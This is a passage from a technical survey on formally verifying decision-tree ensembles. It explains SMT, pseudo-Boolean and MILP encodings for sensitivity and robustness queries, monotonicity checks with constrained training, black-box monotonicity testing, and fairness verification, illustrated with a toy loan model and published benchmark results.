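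An SMT formula can leave open which feature changes. Devos and colleagues added a yes/no variable for each feature that records whether the two inputs differ in it, and required exactly one of them to be true. They applied this to a model with 50 trees that predicts how many views a YouTube video will get from the words in its title and description. They asked whether adding a single word could change the prediction by a factor of 100. In one of the solver's answers, adding "remix" to a list of words raised the prediction from 200,000 views to 30 million.

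### Prune, divide and conquer

SMT solvers often run out of time on the full formula. Devos and colleagues therefore first prune the trees by deleting every branch that no permitted input can reach, as Veritas also does. These branches are usually easy to find because the search does not involve the scores. Einziger and colleagues use the same idea and prove that pruning never changes the answer.

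In a test on handwritten digits, where each pixel could change only slightly, pruning removed 80 per cent of about 5,000 leaves on average, and the solver then finished easily. A two-input question about the whole domain offers less to prune, since it relates the inputs to each other but does not say where they lie. The full method therefore also divides the domain:

1. Remove all branches that the question and the current part of the domain make unreachable.
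2. Run the SMT solver with a time limit, and record the answer if there is one.
3. If time runs out, split this part of the domain in two at one of the ensemble's own tests, and return to step 1 with each half.

In step 3, the algorithm picks the test that makes the most leaves unreachable in the two halves. Splitting the loan model at an income of 40 removes three of its six leaves in each half, while splitting by group removes only two, so the algorithm chooses income. Nobody with an income below 40 gets a loan, so that half contains no counterexample to independence from the group. The other half contains the pair with an income of 50.

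The property holds if and only if no part contains a counterexample. The parts are independent, so several machines can work on them at the same time. As with VoTE, a run that stops early still proves the property for the parts it has cleared. On 50 questions about the YouTube model, some runs timed out when the solver received the full formula, but none did with the complete method.

### Thresholds and leaves as bits

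In a question about changing a few chosen features, the inputs matter only through the tests they pass. Ahmad and colleagues use this to replace all the real-valued inputs with bits, which are variables that are either 0 or 1. Their tool, SensPB, searches for two inputs that agree on all features outside a set S and get confidently different predictions:

σ(f(x)) ≥ 0.5 + p and σ(f(x′)) ≤ 0.5 − p

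The number p is called the gap. Inverting the sigmoid turns these conditions into limits on the scores:

f(x) ≥ δ and f(x′) ≤ −δ, where δ = ln((0.5 + p) / (0.5 − p))

A gap of 0.15, for example, requires probabilities of at least 0.65 and at most 0.35, which correspond to scores of at least 0.62 and at most −0.62.

SensPB expresses the search in pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between a weighted sum of bits and a constant. The encoding has four parts.

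**Threshold bits.** The tool sorts the ensemble's thresholds for each feature, θ₁ < θ₂ < … < θₖ. The bit bⱼ is 1 if the input's value is below θⱼ. A value below one threshold is also below all higher ones, so the encoding includes the constraints b₁ → b₂ → … → bₖ, where the arrow means "implies". Without them, the solver could choose an income that is below 40 but not below 60. Of the 2^k ways to set k bits, only k + 1 satisfy the constraints, one for each interval the thresholds create.

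To keep the features outside S unchanged, the encoding requires x and x′ to have the same threshold bits for each of them. Equal bits put a feature's two values in the same interval, so they pass the same tests. The values may still differ, but we can give both inputs the same value without changing either score.

Each node of each tree has a node-visit bit, which is 1 if the input visits the node. The root's bit is always 1. If the input visits a node, the left child's bit must be 1 if the input passes the node's test, and the right child's bit must be 1 if it fails. In each tree, exactly one leaf's bit is 1.

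**Scores.** The score is the sum of all leaf values, each multiplied by the bit of its leaf. It must be at least δ for x and at most −δ for x′.

For the loan model and the question about the group, let u₁ and u₂ be the leaf bits of tree 1 and v₁ to v₄ those of tree 2, in the order of their values in the formulas above. The bits n₁ and n₂ stand for the two lower tests in tree 2. The constraints for x are:

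| Part | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Threshold bits | a = 1 if income < 40; h = 1 if g < 0.5 |
| Unchanged features | a = a′ |
| Tree 1 | a → u₁; not a → u₂; u₁ + u₂ = 1 |
| Tree 2, inner nodes | a → n₁; not a → n₂ |
| Tree 2, leaves | n₁ and h → v₁; n₁ and not h → v₂; n₂ and h → v₃; n₂ and not h → v₄; v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ = 1 |
| Score | −2u₁ + 2u₂ + v₁ − v₂ + 0.5v₃ − 2.5v₄ ≥ δ |

The constraints for x′ are the same with primed bits, except that its score must be at most −δ. No ordering constraints are needed because each feature has only one threshold.

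The encoding is wrong without the rule of one leaf per tree, though Ahmad and colleagues describe the rule as an optional aid to the solver. The other constraints force the bits of visited leaves to be 1 but do not force the remaining bits to be 0. For example, an applicant in group 1 with a low income reaches the leaves worth −2 and −1. Without the rule, the solver could also set the bits of the leaves worth 2, 1 and 0.5 to 1, giving a false score of 0.5.

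Threshold bits are less suited to global robustness because they record which interval contains a value, not how close it is to another value. An SMT formula can directly require two incomes to differ by at most ε. Chen and colleagues instead add two bits for every threshold, one for a slightly lower threshold and one for a slightly higher one, to encode whether a value lies within the allowed distance of the original threshold. Two values on opposite sides of a threshold can both be within that distance of it but up to twice that distance apart, so the distance in a reported pair needs checking.

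### Rounding the leaf values

Pseudo-Boolean solvers need whole-number weights, as Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues note in their slides, *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*. Leaf values are usually fractions, so SensPB multiplies them by a precision factor α and rounds the results:

sum of ⌈α · value⌉ over the leaves that x reaches ≥ ⌊α · δ⌋

sum of ⌊α · value⌋ over the leaves that x′ reaches ≤ ⌈−α · δ⌉

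The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up and ⌊ ⌋ round down. The rounding only loosens the constraints, so every real counterexample still satisfies them. If the solver finds no solution, the model has no pair with the required gap, and this proof is valid for any α.

A reported pair may fall slightly short of the gap. Rounding changes each of the M leaf values in a sum by less than 1, and the limit by less than 1 as well. After dividing by α, this guarantees:

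f(x) ≥ δ − (M + 1)/α and f(x′) ≤ −δ + (M + 1)/α

In the loan model, a gap of 0.1 gives a δ of about 0.41, and the pair with scores of 2.5 and −0.5 is a genuine counterexample. With a gap of 0.15, the second score would have to be at most −0.62, so no counterexample exists. If α = 20, the limit for x′ is −12. The applicant in group 1 has a scaled score of 40 − 50 = −10, which is too high, so the solver correctly finds no solution. If α = 2, the limit of −1.24 rounds up to −1. The scaled score is 4 − 5 = −1, so the solver reports a false counterexample.

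Running the model on the pair exposes such an error. A large enough α also prevents it, because the ensemble has only finitely many scores and one of them comes closest to the limit without reaching it. Once (M + 1)/α is smaller than that score's distance from the limit, every reported pair is exact. Ahmad and colleagues set α to ten times the number of trees in their main experiments, so a score could miss its limit by about 0.1, but their gap of 0.15 still guarantees opposite labels. Higher precision added little run time, which stayed between 15 and 23 seconds as they raised α from 100 to 1,000,000 on a model with 60 trees.

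### The MILP alternative

MILP solvers accept fractional weights, so they do not need this rounding. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, developed the encoding that later work builds on. They wanted to find the smallest change to a given input that alters its label, which takes only one copy of the ensemble. Their encoding has the same threshold bits and ordering constraints as SensPB, but it links the threshold bits directly to the leaves, without node-visit bits. For tree 2 of the loan model, the constraints are:

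v₁ + v₂ = a = 1 − (v₃ + v₄)

v₁ ≤ h ≤ 1 − v₂

v₃ ≤ h ≤ 1 − v₄

The first line covers the root. If income is below 40, then a = 1 and the active leaf is one of the two on the left. The other lines cover the two group tests. They are inequalities because the input might not reach a given group test, in which case both leaves below it are 0 whatever the value of h. The leaf variables can take any value from 0 to 1, but the constraints force them to be whole numbers once the threshold bits are, so the solver only has to branch on the threshold bits.

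Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, extend this encoding to two inputs in their tool SViM. Simply writing the encoding twice produced a tool slower than SensPB, so they made three additions.

SViM starts with leaves whose paths never test a feature that may change. If x reaches such a leaf, so does x′, and SViM encodes this as an equation. In the loan model, every leaf of tree 1 is of this kind when only the group may change. These leaves contribute equally to both scores, so the remaining leaves must account for the whole difference of at least 2δ, which SViM adds as another constraint. For example, a gap of 0.4 requires a difference of about 4.4. The leaf values in tree 2 differ by at most 3.5, so the solver can rule out this gap without considering tree 1.

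Both additions follow from the existing constraints, and Varshney and colleagues prove that they leave the set of solutions unchanged. The third addition is an objective to maximize the difference between the two scores. Any pair with the required gap would be enough, but the objective helps guide which options the solver tries first. SViM can also replace this objective with one that favours realistic inputs.

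### Run times

Ahmad and colleagues compared SensPB with a plain SMT encoding and with Veritas, the best-first search tool. They tested one feature at a time, with a gap of 0.15 and a limit of one hour per run. The table gives average times in seconds for a selection of their boosted models:

| Data set | Trees | Features | SensPB | Plain SMT | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 9 | 5.8 | 57.2 | 198.1 |
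| Cod-rna (RNA sequences) | 80 | 8 | 8.3 | 106 | 346.2 |
| MNIST (two digits) | 50 | 784 | 14.9 | timeout | timeout |
| IJCNN (a competition data set) | 60 | 23 | 330.7 | timeout | out of memory |
| Higgs | 100 | 28 | 1,188 | timeout | timeout |

On the smallest models, with only four trees, all three tools took about 3 seconds. The MNIST and Higgs experiments covered only ten features each. The averages also don't show that run times varied widely between features. On Higgs, the fastest SensPB run took 130 seconds, while at least one run reached the one-hour limit.

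The plain SMT version used the same solver, Z3, so the encoding probably explains most of the difference. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the task resembles a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items whose values must add up to a target, and that the plain SMT encoding hides this structure from the solver. A dedicated pseudo-Boolean solver was about as fast as Z3. However, Ahmad and colleagues wrote the SMT baseline themselves, following an earlier published method, and a better-tuned version might have been faster.

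The times for Veritas are harder to interpret because it was solving a different problem. SensPB can stop at the first pair with the required gap, whereas Veritas searched for the largest possible difference between two scores. That search is more work and does not always answer the original question. For example, if we added 0.6 to every score in the loan model, the largest difference would be between scores of 3.1 and 0.1, and both applicants would get the loan.

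Ahmad and colleagues also stopped Veritas early and compared its best result so far with SensPB's. On Cod-rna, they reported that Veritas matched SensPB on only three of the eight features, even after an hour. This doesn't fit the average of 346 seconds Veritas took to find the exact maximum, since SensPB can't find a pair with a larger difference than the maximum. The run times are therefore better evidence than this comparison.

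The number of trees predicts difficulty poorly. SensPB averaged 16 seconds for a 200-tree model trained on random data, far less than for the 60-tree IJCNN model. The required gap can matter more. On an IJCNN model, a run took about 16 seconds with a gap of 0.1 and 17 seconds with 0.2, but 1,100 seconds with 0.4. Devos and colleagues saw a similar jump on census data, where their solver timed out only for a narrow range of confidence levels.

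SViM has since outperformed SensPB. Varshney and colleagues compared the two tools and the basic two-copy MILP encoding on 1,290 questions about single features, using binary models with 4 to 800 trees. Each run had one processor core and a limit of one hour. SViM was on average about five times as fast as SensPB and eight times as fast as the basic MILP encoding, excluding 187 questions that took less than a second. SensPB timed out on 205 questions and the basic encoding on 153, while SViM answered all of them. SViM also handles models with more than two classes, which SensPB does not.

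## Monotonicity: does the score always move the right way?

Lenders often know whether a feature should raise or lower the predicted risk of default. More debt, more missed payments and a lower income should all raise it. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes credit risk as a natural field for such rules. A monotone model also makes decisions easier to justify, because a higher income can't cause an applicant to be rejected.

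Training on monotone data does not guarantee a monotone model. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) gives an example with five bank customers. In the data, customers with longer contracts never get smaller loans. A decision tree that fits all five rows still lowers the loan from "high" to "medium" when the contract length of a customer with an income of 30 rises from 9 to 10.

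### The score, the label and several features

The base formula for monotonicity compares scores. The version for labels counts a rejection as lower than an approval:

for all x, x′ in X: (xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i ≠ j) → label(x) ≤ label(x′)

If the score is monotone, the label is too, because it depends only on whether the score is at least zero. But the label can be monotone even when the score is not. Suppose we swapped the two scores of group 1 in the loan model, so that low incomes got −0.5 and high incomes −3. The lender would still reject everyone in the group, so the label would be monotone in income, but a higher income would lower the score by 2.5. This would matter if the lender also used the score to set credit limits.

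Monotonicity in a set F of features allows all of them to rise together:

for all x, x′ in X: (xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ for every j in F, and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i not in F) → f(x) ≤ f(x′)

If each feature has its own fixed range, monotonicity in F is equivalent to monotonicity in each feature of F separately. We can get from x to x′ by raising one feature at a time, and no step lowers the score. A verifier can therefore check the features one by one. The argument can fail if the domain also has rules that link features, because an intermediate point might break one.

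Sharma and Wehrheim also define a strong version, which lets all features outside F change freely. If F contains only income, two applicants with the same income would have to get the same prediction, since neither earns more than the other, so the prediction could depend only on income. The loan model does not satisfy this version because two applicants who both earn 50 can score 2.5 and −0.5. In the literature, "monotonicity" usually means the weaker version, as it does here.

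### Comparing neighbouring segments

A monotonicity check does not need to compare every pair of incomes. The ensemble's thresholds for feature j, θ₁ < θ₂ < … < θₖ, divide its range into k + 1 segments. If all other features stay fixed, the score takes one value per segment, s₀, s₁, …, sₖ from left to right. The score never falls exactly when

s₀ ≤ s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₖ

Each inequality compares two neighbouring segments, and together they imply the inequality for any two segments further apart. With 50 thresholds, this requires 50 comparisons instead of 1,275. The same argument works for labels.

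When the feature crosses θᵢ and nothing else changes, only trees that test the feature at θᵢ can change their output. The other trees contribute equally to both scores, so the verifier can also leave them out when it compares the scores.

The loan model has one income threshold, at 40. Crossing it raises the score from −1 to 2.5 in group 0 and from −3 to −0.5 in group 1, so these two comparisons prove monotonicity in income. In a larger model, every comparison must hold for all possible values of the other features, and checking this still requires a search.

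### Testing one tree at a time

A much faster test examines each tree separately. If every tree is monotone in a feature, so is the ensemble. To prove this, take any two inputs x and x′ that differ only in feature j, with xⱼ < x′ⱼ. By assumption, Tₘ(x) ≤ Tₘ(x′) for every tree m. Adding these inequalities and the base score gives

f(x) = β₀ + T₁(x) + … + T_M(x) ≤ β₀ + T₁(x′) + … + T_M(x′) = f(x′)

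Kumar states this as a proposition for any additive model. If the trees have weights, such as learning rates, the weights must not be negative, because a negative weight would turn a rising tree into a falling one. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a framework for predicting how well substances dissolve, includes this condition in its version of the proof. The result still holds with rounding, as long as the software always adds the trees in the same order, because rounding never makes the smaller of two numbers the larger.

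A single tree is easy to check by comparing pairs of leaves, since a tree with 32 leaves has only 496 pairs. The boxes of two leaves never overlap, so if their ranges overlap on every feature except j, one box must lie entirely below the other on feature j. The tree is monotone in feature j if, in every such pair, the lower box's leaf value is no larger than the upper box's.

The test is sound but incomplete. In the loan model, tree 1 rises from −2 to +2 at an income of 40, but tree 2 falls from +1 to +0.5 in group 0 and from −1 to −2.5 in group 1. Tree 2 fails the test, although the ensemble is monotone.

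A less strict test allows one tree's increase to offset another's decrease. For each threshold, we find the smallest change in each tree's output when the feature rises past it, and add up these changes. At an income of 40, tree 1 always gains 4 and tree 2 never loses more than 1.5, so every applicant's score rises by at least 2.5, which proves that the loan model is monotone. Like the largest-leaf bound for output ranges, the sum can be too pessimistic, because the worst cases of different trees may require different inputs. If the sum is negative, the verifier has to search for an actual pair of inputs that violates monotonicity.

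### Monotone constraints during training

XGBoost and LightGBM, another widely used boosting library, can enforce monotonicity during training. The user marks each feature with 1 for increasing, −1 for decreasing or 0 for no constraint. XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* demonstrates the effect on artificial data that combines a rising trend with a wave. An unconstrained model reproduces the wave, while a constrained one keeps only the trend.

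According to Koklev, both libraries restrict the candidate splits and bound the leaf values. For an increasing feature, the left child of a split must not have a higher value than the right child. This rule alone does not guarantee monotonicity. Suppose a split on income gives the left child 0.3 and the right child 0.6. A later split below the left child could still create a leaf with value 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 given to applicants with higher incomes.

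LightGBM's basic method prevents this by setting a bound of 0.45, halfway between the two values. Leaves that later grow on the left must stay at or below 0.45, and those on the right at or above it. Splits on other features pass the existing bounds to both children.

Two inputs that differ only in income can separate in a tree only at a node that tests income, where the lower income goes left and the higher one goes right. The lower-income input then ends at a leaf whose value is at most the midpoint, and the higher-income input at a leaf whose value is at least the midpoint. Every tree is therefore monotone, and so is their sum, for all inputs and not only the training data.

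The midpoint rule is stricter than necessary. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) continues the example with a second split, which divides the right side into an upper part worth 0.5 and a lower part worth 0.8. Some points in the lower part of the left side have a true value of 0.7, but the midpoint rule limits them to 0.45. A looser rule raises the limit to 0.5, the lowest value on the right. The most precise rule compares each region only with the regions directly to its right, so the limit is 0.8 and the points can have their true value.

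Both alternatives need more bookkeeping, because a split in one branch can change the limits in another. On census data, the best variant's loss was up to 1 per cent lower than the midpoint rule's early in training and about 0.1 per cent lower later. LightGBM now offers the three methods as "basic", "intermediate" and "advanced". Basic is the default, although it over-constrains the predictions, according to LightGBM's documentation.

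The guarantee has limits. LightGBM cannot constrain categorical features, and it does not enforce the constraints when it fits linear functions in the leaves instead of constants. In XGBoost, constraints can eliminate every candidate split at a node, which leaves some trees unnecessarily shallow.

The guarantee also depends on the training software working correctly. Sharma and Wehrheim found violations in two of ten LightGBM models they had trained with constraints, and did not identify the cause. Devos and colleagues reproduced the example from XGBoost's documentation and proved with a two-copy query that the models were monotone. Constrained training is supposed to make every tree monotone, and the per-tree test can check this with little computation.

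### Four rules for earthquake sites

Kumar combined training constraints with verification in the study of lateral spreading. The data describe 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand, 42 per cent of which spread. The four features are groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, ground slope and peak ground acceleration, a measure of shaking in units of gravity (g). Each model had to satisfy four rules:

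| Rule | Sites it applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Deep groundwater | groundwater deeper than 5 m | score not above 0 |
| Shaking | any two sites that differ only in shaking | stronger shaking never lowers the score |
| Distance | more than 2.5 km from a free face, shaking below 0.35 g | score not above 0 |
| Flat ground | as for distance, with a slope below 0.1% | score not above 0 |

Only the shaking rule is a monotonicity property. The flat-ground rule follows from the distance rule, and Kumar included it to see whether violations persist where spreading is least plausible.

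Besides XGBoost, the study covers explainable boosting machines (EBMs). An EBM adds up one step function per feature and further step functions for pairs of features, so the proof for sums of trees applies to it as well. The results for the main models were:

| Model | Accuracy | Deep groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
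| XGBoost, three features constrained | 69.3% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| EBM, shaking constrained | 70.5% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| EBM, all four features constrained | 67.2% | violated | proved | proved | proved |

For the unconstrained XGBoost model, the solver found a counterexample to each rule within a second. In the counterexample to the shaking rule, increasing the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowers the score by 0.15. Earlier work had suggested this flaw using SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from individual features.

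Kumar then retrained XGBoost so that the score could only fall as groundwater depth and distance increased, and only rise as shaking increased. The solver proved the shaking rule for this model in two ways. Using a formula with two copies of the ensemble took 480 seconds, while checking the 100 trees one by one took 0.6 seconds in total. The per-tree test succeeded because the training constraints had made every tree monotone in shaking. It would have failed on an ensemble like the loan model, where some trees break the rule but others offset them.

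SHAP can be misleading about rules on the level of the score. The unconstrained model gives one site with groundwater at 5.65 metres a 91 per cent probability of spreading, which violates the groundwater rule. SHAP ranks groundwater as the least important of the four features for this prediction, so an engineer would see a steep site with strong shaking and might find the prediction reasonable.

### Why constraints cannot enforce a limit

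A monotone constraint controls only the order of the scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves a monotone model monotone, but a large enough constant makes every score positive. For example, the loan model rejects everyone with an income below 40. If we raised its base score from 0 to 1.5, low earners in group 0 would score 0.5 and get the loan. The model would still be monotone in income, but it would break the rule that low earners are never approved.

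The same applies to the groundwater rule. In a constrained model, deeper groundwater never raises the score, but a site with groundwater at 5 metres can still score above zero if it is close to a free face and strongly shaken. The distance rule applies only when a site is both far from a free face and weakly shaken. Constraints on distance and shaking fix the direction of each effect, but neither requires the score to be negative at such a site.

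Constraints can still help a model satisfy such rules. The EBM with all four features constrained meets the distance and flat-ground rules, though only verification could confirm this. It breaks the groundwater rule at a site with groundwater at 5.003 metres, where it predicts a probability of 50.3 per cent. A solver returns any counterexample, not necessarily the worst, so this one does not establish the thin margin Kumar describes. If the model is monotone in all four features, ground steeper than this site's 2.5 per cent slope and shaking stronger than its 0.46 g can only raise the score further.

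Monotonicity in every feature also makes limits much easier to check. The highest score in a box is then at the corner where each increasing feature has its largest permitted value and each decreasing feature its smallest. To check the groundwater rule, we would run the model once, on a site with groundwater just below 5 metres underground, no distance to the free face, and the steepest slope and strongest shaking in the domain. If that score is not above zero, no site breaks the rule.

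### The cost in accuracy

The constraints reduced the accuracy of Kumar's XGBoost model by 13.2 percentage points. A model that always predicts "no spreading" would be right about 58 per cent of the time, since that share of the sites did not spread. The constrained model therefore lost more than half of the original model's advantage over this trivial prediction. The constraints covered three features, so not all of the loss is due to the shaking rule, but constraining shaking alone reduced the EBM's accuracy by 9.6 points.

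Kumar also compared 33 model variants that differed in tree depth, number of trees and number of feature pairs. The 12 unconstrained XGBoost models were 74.0 to 84.2 per cent accurate, and the 12 constrained ones were 68.3 to 70.0 per cent accurate. The nine EBMs showed a similar gap. No variant was both more than 80 per cent accurate and fully compliant.

In this comparison, "compliant" refers only to the shaking rule. Kumar measured compliance on 120 sample profiles, varying the shaking in each while keeping the other features fixed, so full compliance doesn't prove that a model always follows the rule. The comparison also covers only one data set, from one earthquake. It doesn't show that every accurate model must break the rule, or that constraints reduce accuracy this much elsewhere.

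For credit scoring, they seem to be much cheaper. Koklev trained constrained and unconstrained models on five data sets with XGBoost, LightGBM and a third library, CatBoost. The main measure was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, measured how good the probabilities themselves were. The table shows the average relative changes across the three libraries:

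| Data set | Training rows | Constrained features | Loss in AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (personal loans) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan (credit cards) | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Poland (company bankruptcies) | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Germany (consumer credit) | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

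These percentages are not directly comparable with Kumar's accuracy figures, but the contrast is large, probably because the constraints fit some datasets better than others. Koklev constrained only features with a clear expected direction and checked it against the training data. In the Christchurch data, nearly every unconstrained profile contained a fall in predicted risk as shaking increased, so the constraint removed a pattern that the models had used. In the Polish results, the predicted probabilities deteriorated far more than the ranking, so AUC alone can miss part of the loss in performance.

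### When monotonicity is too much to ask

Some relationships are not monotone. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found many monotonicity violations in a published classifier, but a number of them matched the labels in the training data. They propose searching for a narrower kind of error, called a glitch, where the output changes abruptly and then changes back. For instance, a university might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65.

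A glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in one feature j, which increases from the first to the last. The score at x must be either higher than both of the other scores or lower than both. For a chosen steepness α, it must also satisfy

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ⱼ − x⁻ⱼ) ≥ α

A monotone model has no glitches, because its score never reverses direction. The converse is not true, since the score of a model without glitches could fall steadily where it should rise. Showing that a model has no glitches therefore does not prove that a higher income never hurts an applicant.

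Chandra and colleagues use MILP or SMT solvers to search for glitches, which they found in almost every published model they examined. In most cases, their tool could handle models with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 within about an hour and a half. In a breast cancer model, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then rose again as a measure of cell deformity increased slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

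### Testing a model whose trees are hidden

All the proofs so far need access to the trees. An auditor who can only submit inputs to a lender's model and observe its predictions has to rely on testing. Random pairs of inputs may miss rare violations, so Sharma and Wehrheim developed verification-based testing, which uses a solver to choose the pairs:

1. Submit a set of mostly random inputs to the hidden model and record its predictions.
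2. Train a single decision tree on these predictions, as an approximation of the hidden model.
3. Use an SMT solver to find a pair of inputs for which this tree violates monotonicity.
4. Generate more such pairs, by forbidding feature values that the solver has already used or by reversing tests along the paths through the tree.
5. Run the hidden model on all the pairs. If one of them violates monotonicity there as well, report it and stop.
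6. Otherwise, add the predictions that the tree got wrong to the training data and return to step 2.

The search also ends if the solver finds no new pairs or the method has tried about 1,000 pairs. Every violation the method reports is real because the method checks each one on the hidden model.

Sharma and Wehrheim trained 90 models with nine learning algorithms on ten data sets, then tested them. Their method, verification-based testing, found monotonicity violations in 68 models. A random method that spreads its test pairs evenly over the input space found violations in 58, and a standard property-based testing tool found them in 42. Only verification-based testing found violations in the two faulty LightGBM models, which had very few violating pairs. It was also the fastest on every model.

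But it missed violations in nine models where at least one other method found them. All nine came from two data sets on which the models had low accuracy, and the decision trees probably approximated those models poorly. Together, the three methods found violations in 77 of the 90 models, and nobody knows how many of the other 13 are monotone.

If the solver finds no violation in step 3, it has proved only that the approximating tree is monotone. Suppose the lender's score dipped for incomes between 60 and 60.01. A sample of 1,000 random incomes from 0 to 100 would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing that range. The approximating tree would then be fitted to data that don't show the dip, and the solver could correctly report that the tree is monotone even though the lender's model is not.

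## Fairness with respect to protected attributes

The loan model is monotone in income, but it still treats people with the same income differently. It gives the loan to an applicant in group 0 who earns 50 but not to an applicant in group 1 who earns the same. Most fairness verifiers for tree ensembles search for this kind of pair. They check independence from a set S of protected attributes, which means that two inputs that agree on all other features must get the same label.

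### One property, several names

This condition has no standard name. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) calls it lack of causal discrimination and classes it as a form of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar outcomes. Ahmad and colleagues prefer "sensitivity" because the same query also applies to features unrelated to discrimination.

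Individual fairness can be a much broader requirement than independence. Its original form requires someone to define how similar any two people are for the task at hand. Devos and colleagues state that their solver cannot check that version. Independence does not need such a definition because it compares only people who are identical apart from the protected attributes.

A further name is fairness through unawareness. It originally stood for a rule about how a program works, namely that it must not explicitly use protected attributes. Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning*, turn this into a rule about results. They split each input into an unprotected part u and a protected part v and require:

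for all u, v, v′: label(u, v) = label(u, v′)

This is the independence condition in different notation. It is more lenient than the original rule because an ensemble can test the group and still satisfy the formula if the effects cancel, for example when one tree adds a point for group 0 and another subtracts it.

The verifier can check several protected attributes one at a time, as with monotonicity in several features, provided that every input reached by changing only some of those attributes is also permitted.

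Ignatiev and colleagues also show that this fairness property is a special case of robustness: it is robustness at every input, where the neighbours of an input are all the inputs with the same unprotected features. Methods that search for adversarial examples can therefore search for fairness violations if the attacker can change only the protected attributes.

An SMT solver ran the check on 40 XGBoost models, ten for each of four data sets. Each model had 50 trees of depth 3 per class. Each check concerned one protected attribute.

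| Data set | Protected attributes | Checks | Proved fair | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | race, sex | 20 | 0 | 12 s | 64 s |
| Compas (reoffending) | sex, five racial categories | 60 | 2 | 0.6 s | 3.4 s |
| German (credit risk) | sex, age | 20 | 0 | 87 s | 1,062 s |
| Ricci (firefighters' promotions) | race | 10 | 0 | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |

The two proofs both concern the racial category "Other". All the other checks found a pair of people whom the model treats differently.

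The training data do not fully explain these failures. Ignatiev and colleagues call a data set biased if two rows agree on all unprotected features but differ in a protected attribute and in their class. Any model that fits such data perfectly must be unfair. Adult and Compas are biased in this sense, but every model trained on German and Ricci, which are not, also failed. The test is weak for German, though, because their encoding has 1,073 yes/no features for only 1,000 rows, so two rows will rarely agree on all unprotected features.

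### Score gaps, confidence and tolerance

A check that nearly every model fails is little help in comparing models. Several variants therefore measure how serious a violation is, or widen the set of people compared.

One variant compares scores instead of labels and allows a gap of at most c. This suits a lender who also uses the score to set the interest rate, because it detects unequal treatment even between people who both get a loan or are both rejected.

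Another variant requires high confidence in both predictions. Ahmad and colleagues, whose tool SensPB searches for such pairs, motivate this requirement with a small ensemble that recommends television shows. Changing one feature moves the score from −1.1 to 0.7, and changing another moves it from 10.1 to −9.9. Both changes flip the label, but in the second case both predictions are almost certain.

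Zhao and colleagues use a definition that Athavale and colleagues developed for neural networks. It lets the unprotected features differ slightly and requires confidence in only one prediction:

for all x, x′ in X: (|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i not in S, xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ for some j in S, and confidence(x) > κ) → label(x) = label(x′)

Here the confidence is the probability of the predicted class. Zhao and colleagues justify the threshold κ on the practical grounds that organizations often already exclude uncertain predictions from automatic decisions. The tolerances εᵢ allow a comparison between, for example, a woman who earns 50 and a man who earns 50.1, a pair that the strict definition treats as unrelated.

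The loan model gives a different result under each variant:

| Variant | When the loan model fails |
|---|---|
| Different labels | at every income of at least 40 |
| Scores more than c apart | below 40 if c < 2; from 40 upwards if c < 3 |
| Both predictions confident (at least 0.5 + p) | from 40 upwards, for p up to about 0.12 |
| One prediction confident (above κ), no tolerance | from 40 upwards, for κ up to about 0.92 |

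The last two rows are far apart because the model's confidence is 92 per cent when it approves someone in group 0, but only 62 per cent when it rejects someone in group 1 with the same income. The lender could report that the model passes with p = 0.15, although the same model fails with κ = 0.9. The applicant in group 1 is refused the loan in either case, and the model's confidence makes no difference to them.

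When the definition tolerates small differences in the other attributes, two applicants can form a counterexample even if the protected attribute did not cause their different labels, because the definition only requires that attribute to differ. Suppose a model approves everyone who earns at least 40 and does not use the group. If incomes may differ by 1, an applicant in group 0 with an income of 40.5 and one in group 1 with an income of 39.5 form a counterexample, although the group affected neither decision.

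### How confident an unfair pair can be

Raising the required confidence step by step measures how much a protected attribute can change a model's prediction. Devos and colleagues did this on the Adult data, using census information to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their XGBoost model had 30 trees and was 86.7 per cent accurate on test data. They raised p step by step, searching each time for two people who differ only in sex, where the model gives one a probability of at least p of earning less than $50,000 and the other a probability of at most 1 − p.

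The solver easily found such pairs for p up to 0.8 and proved that none exist for p above 0.85. It gave no answer within 20 minutes for values in between.

A pair that meets a high threshold also meets every lower one, so there is a single highest p for which a pair exists, and it lies between 0.8 and 0.85. Queries near this limit are the hardest, because there are many solutions to find far below it and the solver can quickly rule out all candidates far above it. Devos and colleagues compare this to the phase transition in satisfiability problems, where the hard instances cluster between those that clearly have solutions and those that clearly do not.

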